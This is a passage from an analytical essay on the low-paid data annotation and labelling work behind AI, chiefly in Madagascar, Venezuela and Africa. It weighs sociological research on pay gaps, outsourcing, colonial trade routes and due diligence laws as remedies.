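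Tubaro and colleagues think this gets the cause wrong. They rely on relational inequality theory, which the sociologists Donald Tomaskovic-Devey and Dustin Avent-Holt developed. *Relational Inequality Theory*, an introductory chapter, explains that resources accumulate in organisations, and people get a share if others accept their claim to one. Organisations also shut some people out, and stronger parties can exploit weaker ones. An engineer at an AI company can ask for a raise when profits grow. A data worker contributes to the same profits but has no standing to ask, even under a contract with a struggling supplier in Antananarivo, because the AI company buys the work from outside.

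Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, repeats the argument and calls the focus on classification too narrow. Madagascar provides the best evidence for this. Workers there have the employment contracts that French platform workers lack, but their pay is still low and often late, so an employment contract would not solve the problem by itself.

Employment status still makes some difference. According to the article, Malagasy employees have steadier pay, as well as equipment and people to learn from, and at least some of this comes from being employed. French platform workers might gain a good deal from the same arrangement.

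The study also does not show that exclusion from the lead firm keeps pay low, because everyone in it worked outside the lead firms. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare an AI company's own data workers with contractors' employees doing the same tasks in the same city. If the AI company's workers earned much more, exclusion would be a good explanation. If they earned about the same, the cause would more likely be the local labour market or the low value that companies place on labelling. This second result is plausible, since Malagasy data workers earn about as much as other people in the country's outsourcing industry.

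Research on other industries gives the claim some indirect support. According to *Exploitation in rent systems*, most recent studies of companies that outsourced work they had once done themselves found that working conditions declined, as people lost predictable pay and chances of promotion. But much data work has been outsourced from the beginning, so there may be no better-paid in-house job to compare it with.

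Neither theory explains why pay differs so much between workers who have the same status. The Latin American comparison by Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues cites average hourly earnings of $4.70 in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia and $1.33 in Africa on the same international platforms. None of these workers are employed by the platforms and all are outside the lead firms, yet the North Americans earn three and a half times as much as the Africans. The researchers attribute the gap partly to stronger competition among workers in poorer countries and partly to lead firms, which reserve some of the best-paid tasks for people who speak a particular language or live in a particular country.

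## Does AI production depend on the Global South, and who is responsible?

The claim that AI production depends on the Global South can mean that AI companies could not manage without workers there, or only that they need cheap labour. It can also mean that the trade in data work keeps poorer countries in low-value work. The DiPLab group's research supports some of these versions much better than others.

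### Could AI companies find the workers elsewhere?

People have to produce and check the data, but some of them already work in rich countries. Casilli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 260,000 data workers in France, where 23 platforms were operating in 2019. These workers do tasks that require knowledge of the French language and culture, which companies can't easily send abroad. A start-up that lost its contractor in Antananarivo could probably find people in France to label its pictures, but at a higher price.

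Even so, companies now buy a great deal of data work in poorer countries. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, found 17 major firms doing such work across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The researchers made the map with members of the African Content Moderators Union, who had worked for two of the largest contractors and knew things the industry keeps secret. The map shows how widely the industry has spread in Africa, but it doesn't measure Africans' share of the world's data work, because a country with one small office counts as much as Kenya.

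AI companies may depend more on poorer countries for minerals than for labour. Tubaro points out that the Democratic Republic of Congo mines three quarters of the world's cobalt, and that Madagascar exports nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, where manufacturers make electronic components. A company can replace a labelling contractor in Madagascar with one in Egypt or the Philippines, but cobalt has to come from where the deposits are. But AI accounts for only part of the demand for these metals.

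### How cheap does the labour have to be?

The start-ups in the 2023 study spent 1% to 5% of project costs on annotation, so they could afford to pay their Malagasy contractors considerably more. But if they moved the work to France and labelling cost ten times as much there, total project costs would rise by 9% for a project that had spent 1% on annotation and by 45% for one that had spent 5%.

A tenfold increase is plausible. In 2021 and 2022 the French minimum wage was between 10 and just over 11 euros an hour, roughly fourteen to twenty times what most of the Malagasy workers earned. Contractors have other costs too, so their prices would differ by less than wages do. AI companies probably don't need wages as low as those in Antananarivo, but some of their products might not be viable at French wages.

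The workers depend on this trade as well. Casilli and colleagues acknowledge that pay in hard currency can give Venezuelans a higher and steadier income than a local job. Malagasy data workers earn about as much as others in the local outsourcing industry, and Argentines often keep a main local job and use the platforms to earn extra dollars. If foreign clients left, many of these people would be worse off. The pay can still be unfair, because workers can benefit from a job even when the client could easily afford to pay more.

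Pidoux and colleagues give a bleaker account. They surveyed 81 workers and found short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages. A national average is a harder standard to meet than the pay in one industry, so the low wages don't contradict the Malagasy finding. The researchers designed the questionnaire to serve the union's organising goals, and it may have attracted workers with more complaints than most.

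Tubaro argues that AI companies leave others to pay part of the cost of this labour. In Argentina, local employers provide the social protection that platforms don't, while many young Malagasy workers live with their parents because they earn too little. The argument is more convincing for Argentina, where the platforms benefit from insurance that another employer helps to pay for. Malagasy parents might have to house an unemployed graduate anyway, in which case even a small wage from data work reduces that cost.

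### Can suppliers move up?

Economists and sociologists call production that crosses borders a global value chain, in which companies in different countries each add value to the product. In an influential framework from 2005, Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon argued that how a lead firm manages its suppliers depends on how complex its orders are, how easily it can put them into written instructions, and how capable the suppliers are. A more capable supplier needs less supervision and can take on more valuable work.

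Malagasy contractors resemble what this framework calls captive suppliers, which depend on their buyers and work under close control. They could in principle take on higher-value work. A contractor that has labelled canteen dishes for years might start writing the annotation guides, then manage the whole data set, and eventually build its own recognition systems.

Tubaro and colleagues find the framework's critics more persuasive. William Milberg and Deborah Winkler argue that lead firms deliberately keep suppliers weak. When a few large buyers encourage many suppliers to compete, the industry has more capacity than it needs and prices stay low. Benjamin Selwyn goes further and calls these arrangements "Global Poverty Chains", in which firms from richer countries sometimes pay workers too little to live on.

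Ownership in Madagascar gives the critics some support. The government created tax-free zones for the textile industry in 1989, and French digital businesses began to arrive soon afterwards. According to The Conversation article by Le Ludec and Cornet, French people own 26 of the 48 digital services companies in the zones, and Malagasy people own nine. Much of the profit may therefore leave the country. But these figures cover all digital services, so the proportions could be different for data work, and they leave out companies outside the zones.

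Clients' control over management may matter more than ownership. According to Tubaro, French clients give some middle-management posts to more experienced contractors in French-speaking North Africa. Malagasy annotators who never run a project have little chance to learn how, and a local company would need that skill to offer more than labelling.

It is less clear that the buyers have the market power Milberg and Winkler describe. France has hundreds of AI start-ups, many of them small, and they themselves depend on the large American technology companies for hosting and computing power. A start-up may dominate a contractor that has no other big client, but it can't set prices for a whole industry. Competition among contractors in many poor countries seems a more likely reason for low prices in Madagascar. Milberg and Winkler's theory fits companies like Meta and Google better, because they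 buy far more data work.

Suppliers take decades to move up to the better-paid stages of AI production, so the group's fieldwork was also too short to show whether they can. Madagascar's longer history is discouraging, because the country has sold services to foreign companies since the 1990s without reaching those stages. But Tubaro also describes repeated political crises that wiped out the country's spells of growth, so lead firms are not solely to blame. Casilli and colleagues list India, by contrast, both as a major source of data work and as a growing producer of AI. India has advantages that Madagascar lacks, including a huge domestic market, but its case shows that a country can supply cheap data work and develop an AI industry at the same time.

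### Does low pay reflect low productivity?

Tubaro and colleagues write that lower pay in the Global South does "not necessarily mean lower productivity". They attribute the lower pay partly to a lack of recognition for work that companies would rather not disclose. They did not measure productivity, which would have required giving the same task to workers in several countries and counting the correct answers per hour.

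A rough check suggests that Tubaro and colleagues are right about productivity. For it to explain the wage gap between France and Madagascar, a French worker would have to label at least fourteen times as many pictures an hour as a Malagasy one. That is hard to believe, since three quarters of the Malagasy workers have some higher education and their employer provides the computers. The case is weaker for Venezuela, where power cuts and old equipment slow people down. Tubaro and colleagues accept this, but suggest that low pay may cause low productivity rather than result from it. They cite evidence that the platforms' management systems limit workers' chances to develop their skills.

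Their explanation of the low pay is less convincing. Outsourcing jobs such as call-centre work pay about the same as data work in Madagascar, though nobody conceals the people who do them. A simpler explanation is that employers pay roughly what they must to attract staff, and graduates in Antananarivo have few better offers. Wages can then stay low even if people work quickly and the public understands what they do. If so, better jobs elsewhere in the economy would raise data workers' pay more reliably than publicity about their role.

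### Colonial routes

Casilli and colleagues combined their findings with earlier research to map the flows of data work. One flow runs from Africa to Europe and another from Latin America to North America. A third runs westward from Asia, especially the Philippines and India, and mostly ends in the United States. The map doesn't show the volume of work on each route. The researchers think these routes resemble colonial relationships, a comparison that can be checked against the history of each route.

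| Route | Former colonial power | Does the route follow the old tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Madagascar, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire to France, often through intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia | France | Yes |
| Philippines to the United States | United States, after Spain | Yes |
| India to the United Kingdom and the United States | United Kingdom | Partly |
| Venezuela and Brazil to the United States, with a smaller flow to Europe | Spain and Portugal | Mostly not |
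| Parts of Africa to China and the Gulf | Several European countries | No |

The chapter makes similar qualifications. It describes the links between French-speaking Africa and French AI companies as a direct replication of an old pattern, but says other routes are more complicated. For Latin America, it uses the phrase "Digital Monroe Doctrine". In the original Monroe Doctrine of 1823, the United States opposed further European colonisation in the Americas, and it later used the policy to justify its own influence there.

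The evidence for a colonial link is strong in the French case. Many workers in Antananarivo speak fluent French, which they learned at school, online or at the Institut français, part of a cultural network that France began in 1883 to extend its influence through language. Le Ludec and Cornet use the researcher Jan Padios's term "colonial recall" to describe how former colonies supply business services to the countries that once ruled them.

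Colonial history is a better explanation of where French orders go than of what the workers earn. Venezuelans work mainly for clients in the United States, which never colonised their country, and probably earn less than Malagasy employees. Venezuela's economic crisis is a much more direct cause of their low pay.

### Data work since 2022

The work has changed since the fieldwork ended. Scale AI, the US company whose subsidiary ran the Venezuelan training experiment, now operates Outlier, a platform where people write prompts for language models and rank the answers. According to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, a statement from the privacy group noyb, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers who supply expert knowledge to technology companies, though they may not all work regularly. Some live in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, so AI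 companies may depend less on the Global South for better-paid data work as harder tasks spread.

People also prepare AI data by recording their work for robots to learn from. Guillaud (2026), in *Employés… à se remplacer*, describes a hairdresser near Dallas who wears a waistcoat with five cameras while cutting hair. A data company pays for the recordings, in addition to what customers pay for their haircuts. One platform reportedly pays more than 35,000 people in about fifteen countries for such recordings. A nail technician quoted in the article earns more than the minimum wage this way but thinks the data are worth far more, because a robot could use what it learns from them for years.

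The lowest-paid work still exists. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) portrays Boris, a student in Cameroon who spends his evenings labelling data in an internet café that runs on an old generator during power cuts. Flamman's *Bakom AI-miraklet sitter Boris i mörkret*, by the same journalist, reports that four hours of teaching AI systems to recognise cars and pedestrians can earn less than a dollar, or under 25 cents an hour. This figure comes from one worker's experience, but it is close to what Venezuelans were estimated to earn solving captchas several years earlier.

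Developers can replace some human labels with synthetic data generated by other models. In 2022, Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers using an AI system's judgements instead of people's, though it still relied on human ratings of helpfulness. Such methods reduce the labour needed for each model, but companies are also building many more models. Tubaro cites a market forecast that spending on data services will rise from $3.77 billion in 2024 to $17.10 billion in 2030, or about 29% a year. Even if the forecast is right, much of the money could go to software and specialists, so it is weak evidence of future jobs in Madagascar.

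Workers and their allies have also begun to use the courts and regulators. Kenyan moderators are pursuing Meta over conditions at its contractors. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under EU data protection law, alleging invasive tracking and compulsory biometric checks. DiPLab collaborated on the complaints and wrote an accompanying report on surveillance, so it is now both a participant in the dispute and a source of research on it. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). No regulator had established wrongdoing by early November.

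### Who should answer for the workers?

Le Ludec's 2026 book, *Les damnés de la donnée*, is an essay published by Raisons d'Agir, which was founded by the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. The title recalls *Les damnés de la terre*, Frantz Fanon's book on colonialism, and the subtitle refers to the "subalternisation" of AI work, or its reduction to a subordinate position. Le Ludec draws on research among Malagasy annotators and the founders of French start-ups. Saliou describes the book as a case for properly valuing the annotators' expertise.

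Members of the African Content Moderators Union want something similar. Pidoux and colleagues write that these workers want recognition of their skills and better conditions, and don't reject the work itself. Recognition could help workers win promotion if clients stopped treating labelling as unskilled. It would do less to raise pay as long as many other graduates were willing to take the same jobs.

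Tubaro and colleagues propose legal changes, and welcome efforts to reclassify platform workers as employees but consider them insufficient. The latest European law, the EU's platform work directive, illustrates why. It requires measures to help determine whether someone is an employee and gives workers the right to contest important automated decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026), but it covers only work done in the EU. Someone in France who ranks answers for Outlier might benefit, but someone doing the same task in Venezuela would not. Nor would annotators in Madagascar, who often have employment contracts already.

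Even in Europe, only four countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). France was still drafting its legislation the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

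Tubaro and colleagues suggest protecting workers outside Europe through due diligence laws, which make lead firms responsible for labour and human rights throughout their supply chains. The Cairo Review of Global Affairs' *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) also argues that multinationals should be responsible for data workers' wellbeing. France has had a due diligence law since 2017. It requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm in their own operations and those of established suppliers.

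The French law applies only to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, including those at subsidiaries. It therefore doesn't cover start-ups with 50 to 70 staff, the kind of company at the centre of the group's research on Madagascar. Tubaro and colleagues say that such laws may need adapting for smaller AI companies, but they don't propose a threshold.

The start-ups' customers might also be held responsible. A retail chain with more than 5,000 employees has to consider serious risks at its established suppliers, which could include the start-up that sells it shoplifting cameras. It is less certain that this duty would extend to the start-up's contractor in Antananarivo. The chain may not know that people there watch the videos.

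The EU adopted its own due diligence directive in 2024, but in December 2025 its legislators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in annual turnover, and to delay compliance until July 2029. The directive also covers non-European companies with that much turnover in the EU, so it could apply to Meta or Google. That would help moderators in Kenya more than annotators in Madagascar.

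A lighter duty for small companies that buy data work would be a sensible addition. A start-up with one or two contractors has far fewer workplaces to check than a carmaker with thousands of suppliers. Pidoux and colleagues also cite research suggesting that conditions at outsourcing companies can improve when clients demand it. The start-up's contract could require that workers be paid on time and receive a minimum wage. Paying the contractor more might not be enough, because each company in the chain takes a share before the worker is paid.

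Such a duty would also have to cover the contractors' informal subcontractors, or it would exclude the worst-paid people. If it applied only to suppliers in Madagascar, start-ups could avoid it by moving their orders to another poor country. The Malagasy government has responsibilities too. Le Ludec and Cornet describe weak legal protection, weak unions and workers who don't know their rights, and French law can't make up for all of that.
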